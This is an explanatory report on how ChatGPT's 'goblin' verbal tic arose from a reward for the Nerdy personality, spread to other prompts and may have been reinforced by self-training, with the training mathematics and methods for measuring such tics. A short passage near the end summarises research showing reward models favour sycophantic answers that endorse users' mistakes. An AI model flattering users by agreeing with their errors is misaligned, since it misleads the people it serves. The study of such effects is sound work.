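# How a rewarded writing style spreads beyond its training context and grows through self-training

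## How training gives a language model its style

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each model has recognisable writing habits, such as using certain words more often than a person would, putting answers in bullet points, or taking a cheerful or dry tone. These habits come from training. In its later stages, developers score the model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A style that developers reward in only one setting may later appear in settings where they never rewarded it. If they then train a newer model on text that the older one wrote, the style can become more common still. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best documented case, the spread of the word "goblin" through ChatGPT's answers.

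A *stylistic trait* here means a measurable feature of how a text is written, as opposed to what it says, such as a word, a metaphor, a format or a tone. A *verbal tic* is a narrower kind of trait, an expression that recurs even though it has little to do with the text's subject or purpose. For example, mentioning goblins in every third answer about database errors is a tic, but mentioning one in a fairy tale is not, because it is part of the story's content.

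### From raw text to a chatbot

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A pretrained model can continue a physics paper or a forum argument in the style of the original. It gives some probability to every style in its data, and the context shifts those probabilities, so it does not yet have a single style.

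Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range of styles a model writes in. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example response, and train the model to imitate the examples. The paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these examples as high-quality human demonstrations. The model learns their style along with their content because it is trained to predict every token of each response. If the demonstrations tend to open with a compliment, the model's responses will too. SFT works just as well on examples written by a model. Training a model, or its successor, on outputs that the model itself produced is called *self-training*.

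Writing good demonstrations is slow, and judging is easier. So developers next show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choice. It reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first response:

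P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one. When the scores differ by one point, the chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer is about 73 per cent. The reward model can use anything in the text that helps predict the judges' choices, and style often does. If judges tend to pick the livelier of two correct answers, the reward model learns to give lively answers higher scores.

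Scores can also come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from another language model with written grading instructions. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats human-preference rewards and machine-checked rewards under one objective, since they differ only in where the number comes from. The term *reward signal* covers scores from any of these sources.

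A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set rules or a manner of speaking. A developer can use one to create a selectable personality, such as OpenAI's "Nerdy", whose system prompt began by casting the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The same weights produce different writing with and without that text. A developer can also attach a reward signal to the personality, as OpenAI did, and apply it only when the system prompt is present. This report calls the prompts where a reward signal applies its *rewarded condition*, and all other prompts *default prompts*.

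### One prompt through sampling, scoring and update

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it wrote itself. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Suppose a company wants to make its "Sailor" personality more convincing. During training, the model receives the Sailor system prompt and a user's question, "Why is the sea salty?"

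The policy generates several responses, called *rollouts*. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the rollouts differ. Suppose there are four. All of them correctly say that rivers carry dissolved minerals to the sea, and one also compares the salt to barnacles gathering on a hull. A grader told to reward salty, good-humoured seafaring talk gives the barnacle response 8 points and the others 5, 4 and 3.

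The average is 5. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the average for that prompt, so the four advantages are +3, 0, −1 and −2. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the statistical paper, sets out the update that follows. In simplified form, with y for the response and x for the prompt:

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(y | x)

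The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The weights move that way if the advantage is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. After this update, the barnacle answer is slightly more likely under the Sailor prompt, and the two weakest answers are slightly less likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and rollouts, often for thousands of batches.

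Methods differ in how they compute advantages. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out compares each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts, which gives the barnacle response 8 − 4 = +4 and multiplies all four advantages by 4/3. Group Relative Policy Optimization, popular for reasoning tasks, uses a closely related comparison within the group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra model to estimate how good each token was. Subtracting an average reduces noise in the updates, and Lambert shows that it leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the number subtracted does not depend on the response itself.

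Methods without PPO's extra model give every token in a rollout the same advantage, which matters a good deal for verbal tics. The word "barnacles" gets +3, and so does each comma, even if the answer scored well only because it had a better opening line.

Across many rollouts most such accidents cancel. A word that turns up equally often in good and bad responses collects as many minuses as pluses. What remains has a simple form. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that contain the word. Averaged over all rollouts for that prompt, the advantage that lands on responses with the word is

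p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the word − mean reward without it)

This is the covariance between the word and the reward. It is positive if answers that mention barnacles score better on average, for whatever reason, even if nobody wrote a rule about barnacles. The comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so a word gains nothing merely by appearing in answers to questions that score well anyway. The push on a rare word starts small. With p at 2 per cent and a one-point gap, it is about 0.02, and it grows as the word becomes more common, until half the responses contain it.

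### The KL penalty and the ideal solution

Left alone, this process can drive a policy towards strange text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for departing from it. For a prompt x the policy π then has to maximise

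average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when policy and reference agree, and it climbs when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

This objective has an exact solution:

π_ideal(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gave the response by exp(r(x, y) / β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses to that prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model output, gives a short derivation that fixes the prompt, requires the probabilities to sum to one, and sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero. Then log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] must equal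 r(x, y) / β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives the formula, and the sum-to-one requirement turns the constant into Z(x). This solution is the only one because the objective is strictly concave.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the number β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase its reward. For example, suppose that under the Sailor prompt the reference model mentions barnacles in 2 per cent of its answers, and that every answer with barnacles scores exactly one point more than every answer without them.

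| β | Share of answers with barnacles in the ideal solution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 75% |

The same one-point preference can therefore have almost no effect or an overwhelming one, depending on β, which is unrelated to the content of the preference. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy produces only the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model could produce. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for every β, so reward can only amplify habits that model already has, even if they are rare.

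When two responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the ideal solution as a filter because it changes the total probability of the well-rewarded responses but not the mix among them. If barnacle answers and plain answers score alike, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's balance between them.

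The formula also treats each prompt separately, so rewards for answers under the Sailor prompt don't affect the solution for the bare question. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the exponential factor cancels against Z and the ideal policy equals the reference model. If training solved this objective perfectly, a reward confined to the Sailor personality would leave responses to default prompts unchanged. The style can therefore spread only because real training departs from this ideal, chiefly by using one set of weights for all prompts. Many codebases for training reasoning models also now turn the penalty off entirely, according to Lambert.

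### Three claims that can come apart

OpenAI's explanation for the goblins makes three claims: a reward for a playful personality favoured creature words, the habit spread to prompts without that personality, and reusing model-written text could then reinforce it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

1. *The reward favours the trait.* Among responses to the same prompt in the rewarded condition, those with the trait score higher on average.
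2. *The trait transfers.* Reward given only in the rewarded condition changes how often the trait appears on default prompts.
3. *Self-training strengthens the trait.* A model trained on its own or its predecessor's outputs shows the trait more often than it would have without that training.

In the Sailor company example, before any reinforcement learning, the model mentions barnacles in 2 per cent of answers under the Sailor prompt and 0.1 per cent of answers to default prompts.

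Suppose first that the grader scores barnacle answers higher. Their rate under the Sailor prompt rises to 20 per cent, but the default rate stays at 0.1 per cent, and a successor the company trains on the model's default answers also has a rate of 0.1 per cent. Here the reward favours the trait, but the other two claims are false.

Now suppose the grader checks only facts. Answers with and without barnacles score the same, and the Sailor rate stays at 2 per cent. But the updates also make the sailor's voice less dependent on the system prompt that is supposed to trigger it. Default answers begin to sound nautical, and 1 per cent of them mention barnacles. The company then performs an *ablation*, repeating the run without one ingredient, in this case the Sailor reward, and the default rate stays at 0.1 per cent. The reward therefore caused the increase on default prompts, even though it never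 favoured the word. A successor trained on these outputs also mentions barnacles in 1 per cent of default answers, so self-training has not raised the rate.

In the last variant, the company does no reinforcement learning. It collects answers the model wrote under the Sailor prompt, 2 per cent of which mention barnacles, deletes the system prompt from the records, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining questions and answers. This self-training alone raises the default rate to about 2 per cent.

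The second and third variants would look much the same to a user who never chose the Sailor personality, because both mention barnacles for no apparent reason. But removing the Sailor reward and retraining would fix only the second model. The third needs a clean set of fine-tuning examples.

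## How creature words spread through ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins on 29 April 2026. OpenAI made all the counts in it, using training records and ChatGPT's production traffic (the answers real users receive). Outsiders can inspect neither source. The events began with a menu option that OpenAI had introduced the previous summer.

### The Nerdy personality and the first rise

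OpenAI first offered the "Nerd" personality on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) lists it as one of four opt-in presets in a research preview, alongside Cynic, Robot and Listener. OpenAI described the assistant to users as "playful and curious", in text that 9to5Mac reprinted. The company said all four presets met its internal standard on sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), but did not mention any check for verbal tics.

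OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November with more personality options. *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post about the launch by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, listed professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical and nerdy. Users soon complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. One of its safety researchers had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and that of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

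Use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent, to 2.75 times its earlier rate. The report's text does not give the starting rate, so the percentage alone does not show how often users saw the word. A rise from 4 mentions per 100,000 answers to 11 would be 175 per cent, and so would a rise from 4 per 1,000 to 11 per 1,000. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

Part of that rise may not have come from the new model's weights, because the launch also changed which personality presets users could choose. If more people used Quirky or Nerdy after the launch, mentions of goblins would have become more common across ChatGPT even if the rate within each preset stayed the same. OpenAI did not break the November figures down by personality. It also counted these two words because someone had already noticed them, so they were more likely to show a rise than words picked at random.

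### GPT-5.4 and the 78-fold gap

GPT-5.4 Thinking reached ChatGPT on 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Staff and users noticed a much larger jump in creature words. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported over successive releases, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Tragic little digital swamp creature", the second of which a count of "goblin" and "gremlin" would miss.

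This time OpenAI split its traffic by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of "goblin" mentions.

For an idea of what those shares mean, suppose that 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions (the 300 is invented). The 2,500 Nerdy responses then contain 200 of them, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 contain 100, or about 1 per 1,000. The ratio between the two rates does not depend on the invented total:

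(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did. Because the published shares are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere between 76 and 80. The ratio is based on total mentions, so one response that mentions goblins five times counts as much as five responses that mention them once each.

The system prompt accounts for some of the gap. The published extract tells the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It does not mention creatures, though OpenAI cut two passages from it. Users may account for some more of the gap, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across the personalities. This argument is fairly weak,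 because a trend in playful online writing would also appear mostly under a playful prompt.

A comparison between models is more informative. The magazine PC Gamer read the following changes off a chart in OpenAI's report, which compares "goblin" mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
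| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient | fell | below 1 |
| Professional | fell | below 1 |

If the 78-fold ratio holds for GPT-5.4, and goblin use in the rest of ChatGPT grew about as much as it did in Default, then the ratio under GPT-5.2 was roughly 78 × 1.64 / 39.8, or about 3. Goblin use grew faster in Quirky and Friendly than in Default but fell in Efficient and Professional, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower. The nerdy system prompt still seems to have gone with a modest excess of goblins in GPT-5.2 and a much larger one in GPT-5.4. OpenAI does not state whether it kept the prompt's wording the same between the two models. If it did, the wording cannot explain most of the 78-fold ratio, and something in how OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 probably does.

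### The reward audit

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was causing the creature words. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not, and to check how each reward signal had scored them. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher on average in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

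This is direct evidence that the reward favoured the trait, and comparing answers to the same task is the right test because the update rule makes the same comparison. However, the percentage shows only how many datasets had an advantage, not how large it was. OpenAI also did not publish the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 positive, and 21 flips of a fair coin would give at least 16 heads about once in 75 tries. If there were 210 datasets and 160 were positive, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result.

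The audit also does not show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or the livelier answers in which they tended to appear. Mother Jones attributed the preference to human evaluators' rankings, but OpenAI's report does not state whether the Nerdy scores came from people's choices, a reward model trained on those choices, or a language model given written instructions.

### Growth without the Nerdy prompt

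Training applied the reward favouring goblins only with the Nerdy prompt, which does not explain why goblins also appeared for users who never chose Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked how often sampled answers mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy training.

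Equal relative growth can mean very unequal absolute growth. If the invented rates from before double, the Nerdy rate rises from 80 mentions per 1,000 answers to 160, and the rate elsewhere rises from 1 to 2. Most users would hardly notice the second change. Its small size may also explain why simple outside tests could miss the habit. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* did not find it in about an hour of trying.

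If the Nerdy reward changed weights that the model also uses for every other prompt, both curves should rise in parallel. But other parts of the same training run could also produce this pattern. For example, if a separate reward for lively writing applied to all prompts and favoured creature metaphors, both curves would rise together even if the Nerdy reward contributed nothing to the growth on default prompts. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy signal was the one that stood out, but it doesn't rule it out.

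The parallel rise is also hard to reconcile with the production figures. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, "goblin" mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy but by only 64 per cent under Default. The results may differ because the training samples presumably follow one model through part of its training, while the production figures compare two finished models with different users and topics. Later training may also have reduced the habit on default prompts. OpenAI was changing the default personality too, and gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational system prompt in January 2026. The April report does not explain the discrepancy, so "nearly the same relative proportion" should be read as describing the training samples, not what users saw.

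In the production figures, growth was also roughly smaller the less playful the preset, declining from Nerdy through Quirky and Friendly to Default, and use of the words fell under Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy training did cause the growth in other presets, its effect varied widely among them.

### The feedback loop OpenAI proposes

OpenAI then proposed a five-step mechanism for how the habit could keep growing from one model to the next. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

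| Step | Evidence that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI built a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy personality |
| Some rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic | Creature-word answers scored higher in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| The tic becomes more common in rollouts | Mention rates rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers use model-written rollouts for SFT | GPT-5.5's SFT data held "many" examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" |
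| The next round of training makes the model produce the tic still more readily | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, which could have other causes |

The search of the SFT data is the only evidence specific to self-training, and it is weak. OpenAI did not give a count or a share of the dataset. Any large collection of text mentions goblins sometimes, so a figure would need to be compared with an earlier model's SFT data or with human writing on the same subjects. OpenAI also did not report how many of the examples were rollouts from an earlier model, or whether that model wrote them under the Nerdy prompt. If it did, and the answers were stored without the prompt, they could raise the default rate by themselves, as in the Sailor company's last variant.

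The same search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI said only that once training has rewarded a tic, later training "can spread or reinforce it elsewhere", especially if developers reuse the outputs in SFT or in preference data (the compared pairs that train a reward model). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* was less cautious and reported that a feedback loop had spread the habit to other modes, as though OpenAI had measured it.

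### The repairs, and why GPT-5.5 rose again

OpenAI's first fix was to retire the Nerdy personality and move its users to the default one. In the release notes for 17 March 2026, OpenAI said the change was "to simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. GPT-5.4 Thinking then used fewer creature words, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement.

A drop of that kind requires no change to the model. Nerdy had supplied two-thirds of all goblin mentions. If its former users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the total would immediately fall by about 66 per cent. The other third, which transfer is supposed to explain, would remain.

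OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. Such a filter needs some care because these words are sometimes relevant, as "frog" is in an answer about pond life.

These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI released it in late April without a Nerdy option, but its production traffic still showed more goblins and gremlins than GPT-5.4's. Removing the personality took its system prompt out of users' conversations but did not change GPT-5.5's training data, which already contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the Nerdy reward, as OpenAI reported only that the model never launched with the personality. The renewed rise could therefore come from the reused text, from the reward acting on shared weights, or from both.

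Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the text that Codex places before every conversation. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that OpenAI had publicly posted the text on the code-sharing site GitHub with the rest of Codex's command-line program. The text included the ban twice, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

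Mother Jones credits Wired with the first news report of the instruction, on 28 April. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, but readers had already begun to infer the reason for the ban. Ethan Mollick reasoned, in a post that Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduced, that developers keep system prompts as short as they can, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

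Arena, a service that collects people's judgements of competing models, posted a plot of creature words in successive GPT models, which *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes. Arena said that it saw the same rise in its own traffic and that it had not told the models to avoid mentioning gremlins. This is the closest thing to an independent check on OpenAI's production figures, though it doesn't show what caused the rise.

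An instruction like this suppresses the words but doesn't remove the model's habit of using them. Users can easily see this with a short command that OpenAI published for those who want the creatures back. The command copies GPT-5.5's standing instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the remaining lines, without changing the model's weights.

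The April report covers models only up to GPT-5.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked at the time that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI's release notes for late May describe a more natural writing style in GPT-5.5 Instant, and those for September and October introduce GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models. None of these entries mentions creature words, but neither did the entry retiring Nerdy, so this is poor evidence that the habit has gone. The first full test of the repairs to training would be a model that OpenAI trained from the start without the reward and on filtered data.

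### What OpenAI did not publish

The report's text gives shares and relative changes, but no absolute rates or confidence intervals. The missing intervals hardly matter for production traffic, because ChatGPT answers so many questions that sampling error must be tiny. They could matter a good deal for the training samples, whose size OpenAI does not state. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin without the Nerdy prompt, a sample of 10,000 answers will contain about 10 mentions, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18. "Nearly the same relative proportion" could then cover a wide range of growth rates.

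The larger omission is that OpenAI reported no repeated training runs. It would have had to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward and count goblins on default prompts to test transfer, and repeat GPT-5.5's fine-tuning without the reused creature-word examples to test self-training. Each ablation could be very expensive for a model of this size. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model stops mentioning goblins, that result alone will not show whether the reward or the reused data had sustained the mentions.

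## Measuring a verbal habit and testing whether the reward favours it

Checking whether another model has a verbal habit like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, or whether a repair worked, starts with counting, and the result can depend a good deal on what is counted.

### Counting a word

The obvious measure is the number of occurrences per thousand words. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also defines *response incidence*, the share of responses in which a pattern occurs at least once. Suppose the word "goblin" appears 60 times in 1,000 answers of 300 words each. The rate is 0.2 per thousand words, however those occurrences are distributed. The incidence is 6 per cent if 60 answers contain the word once each, but 0.6 per cent if six answers about a fantasy game contain it ten times each. Incidence is therefore the better guide to how many users see the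 word at least once.

Incidence also depends on length, because a longer answer has more room for a particular word. A model that uses a word once in every 10,000 words will include it in about 2 per cent of 200-word answers and about 6 per cent of 600-word answers. A new model that writes longer answers can therefore seem to have developed a verbal habit when it hasn't. Counting uses per thousand words corrects for this if the word can appear anywhere, but not if it's part of a stock opening phrase, which occurs once per answer regardless of length. It's safest to report incidence, the rate per thousand words and the average answer length together.

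Neither measure separates a tic from a legitimate use. Wu and colleagues propose a second count, *unwarranted incidence*, which includes only responses where a reader judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. Readers can estimate this from a random sample of the matches. If 2 per cent of responses contain "goblin", and readers find 70 of 100 sampled matches unnecessary, the unwarranted incidence is about 1.4 per cent. The readers need examples of both the tic and appropriate use, and the investigator should report how often the readers agree.

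Researchers should choose the words to track from one sample and test them on another. If a model uses 1,000 words at a steady rate, each averaging 10 mentions per sample, one or two will reach 21 mentions in any one sample by luck. Someone who picks those words and reports that their use has doubled is reporting noise. In a fresh sample, each would appear about 10 times.

### Comparing the count with human writing

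A count only suggests overuse if there is something to compare it with. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each of several models write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts. They then divided the frequency of each word and short phrase by its frequency in human text:

ρ = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

For Google's Gemma-3-12b, the name "Elara" had a ratio of 85,513. The phrase "heart hammered ribs" (with small words such as "against" removed) had a ratio of 1,192. The pattern "It's not X, it's Y" was 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing. Models from the same family overused similar words, but different families overused different ones, so a list built from one company's model is a poor test of another's.

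With this method, nobody has to guess the word in advance. OpenAI looked for "goblin" because a researcher happened to notice it, whereas a ranked list of ratios could have turned up "raccoon" and "pigeon" as well. But the ratio becomes enormous for any word that people hardly ever write, which mostly explains why "Elara" scores so high. The single-word comparison also measured the models' fiction against a general list of word frequencies. "Shimmered" (2,882) and "stammered" (2,043) are presumably more common in human stories than in human writing as a whole, so part of their ratio reflects the genre. For phrases, Paech and colleagues used a better baseline, built from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. Ratios are useful for finding candidates, but incidence is a better basis for deciding which of them matter.

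Whether a model seems to overuse em dashes can depend on the baseline. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models and in eight published human essays. The human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 10.62, was far above the human average but well within the human range. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared the writing of 13 models with samples of training text, which for most of the models came from the Pile, a large text collection. On average, the models used em dashes at only 18.4 per cent of the rate in those samples.

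Some of that disagreement comes from the choice of models. Freeburg found no em dashes in two of Meta's Llama chat models, and four of Mahapatra's 13 models are Llamas. Both tested GPT-4o mini and got almost exactly the same result, 1.29 times the human rate. Freeburg's figures put Claude Haiku at 2.3 times the human rate, while no model in Mahapatra's data exceeds 1.29. That difference may be because they tested different versions of Haiku.

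### How many answers a rare word needs

For a word that appears in one answer in a thousand, chance is a serious problem. A standard formula gives the number of responses needed from each of two models to tell incidence p₁ from incidence p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference.

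| Incidence in one model | Incidence in the other | Responses needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 255 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.164% | 50,500 |

The last row matches the 64 per cent growth in goblin mentions under ChatGPT's default personality, assuming an initial incidence of 0.1 per cent. OpenAI can easily collect that many answers, but a user typing questions into a chat window can't. A short trial that finds no goblins is weak evidence that the habit is absent, because at an incidence of 0.1 per cent, 200 answers have an 82 per cent chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, zero mentions in n answers is compatible with a true incidence of up to about 3/n, or 1.5 per cent for 200 answers.

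The required numbers in the table apply only if every response is independent, and ten responses to the same question about dragons are not. If each prompt supplies m responses, and responses to the same prompt have correlation c, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With a correlation of 0.05, a requirement of 23,500 responses rises to about 34,000 at ten responses per prompt and about 140,000 at 100 per prompt. It is therefore much better to ask many different questions than to repeat a few.

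Freeburg's claim that Meta's preference training drove Llama 3.1 8B's em dash use to zero is based on small counts. The base version (the model straight after pretraining) produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the chat version produced none in 9,241. If both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base version's text about one time in 20, and more often if several came from the same essay.

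### Scoring answers with and without the word

After establishing that the habit exists, an investigator next tests whether the reward favours it. This requires access to the reward signal.

1. Take prompts from the rewarded condition, system prompt included, and sample perhaps 64 responses to each from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.
2. Mark the responses that contain the word.
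3. Score every response with the reward signal.
4. For each prompt that has both kinds of response, subtract the mean score without the word from the mean score with it.
5. Average these gaps over prompts, and resample whole prompts to get a margin of error.

OpenAI's audit followed the same logic, but its figure of 76.2 per cent is only a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. That size matters more, because the optimal solution to the training objective depends on the gap divided by β.

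The second step is difficult when the word is rare. If 2 per cent of responses mention goblins, 27 per cent of prompts will have no mention in their 64 responses, and most of the others will have only one or two. The investigator can sample far more responses or ask the model to use the word.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether public reward models favour responses that agree with users' mistakes. They added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses with instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

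Shapira and colleagues then checked whether this gap predicts behaviour. *Best-of-N* selection draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger pressure from the reward. Increasing N made the chosen answers agree with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often where correction had scored higher. They had measured the gaps on responses from a different model, which makes the result more convincing. The same mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks, including a particular word, although sycophancy is a much broader trait.

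They also prove that the gap in average score determines the direction of change only when training pressure is weak. Suppose that plain answers always score 0.4, while nine goblin answers in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. In the ideal solution, the odds of a goblin answer fall slightly under a strong KL penalty (β = 10) but nearly double at β = 1, because the exponential in the formula gives so much weight to the rare score of 3. An auditor therefore needs to look at the whole distribution of scores.

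### Changing only the word

Comparing scores in this way establishes only a correlation. As *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains, if the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will appear to penalise negativity. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences in topic, but goblin answers may still be longer, funnier or better explained than the others.

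The correlation between the word "goblin" and high scores is enough to predict whether the word will spread at first, because training reinforces whatever accompanies a high score. The cause of the correlation affects what happens later and how to fix the habit. If the grader rewards liveliness, and lively answers just happen to mention goblins more often, the word's advantage should shrink once nearly all answers are lively. In that case, the model could still develop another lively tic if goblins were banned. If the grader rewards the mention of goblins itself, the word keeps its advantage even among equally lively answers.

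To find out which it is, the investigator has to change the word and leave the rest alone. The quantity of interest, the *average treatment effect*, is

average of [score of the response with the word − score of the same response without it]

Language models can write the missing versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to change one attribute, preserve everything else, and then check its own work. But models still make unrequested changes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos, whatever they had asked it to change.

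Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. Suppose an answer with a goblin scores 6.0, and the goblin accounts for 0.5 points of that. A model removes the goblin but also tidies the prose, which adds 0.7, so the new version scores 6.2. Comparing it with the original suggests that the goblin lowered the score by 0.2 points. The model then puts a goblin back into the tidied version, which now scores 6.7. Both rewrites are equally tidy, so the difference between them is the correct 0.5.

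This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the word. Creature metaphors could easily violate the first condition, because removing one may mean deleting a clause, while adding one means inventing a joke. A third version with a different playful image would help. An investigator could compare the scores of "this bug is a little goblin that moves your files", "this bug is a bored toddler that moves your files" and "this bug moves your files". The difference between the goblin and toddler scores comes from the goblin, and the difference between the toddler and plain scores comes from having a playful image at all.

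Removing a word can also have a different effect from adding it. A grader might favour a goblin in an answer about debugging but penalise one in tax advice. Investigators learn more about training by removing goblins from answers where the model put them, because those are the answers that training reinforces.

### Style preferences in existing reward models

Researchers have found many such preferences, and the preference for length was among the first. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models trained on human preferences favoured longer answers even when the extra text added little. Later work found similar preferences for lists and emojis. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style in simple ways, such as counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

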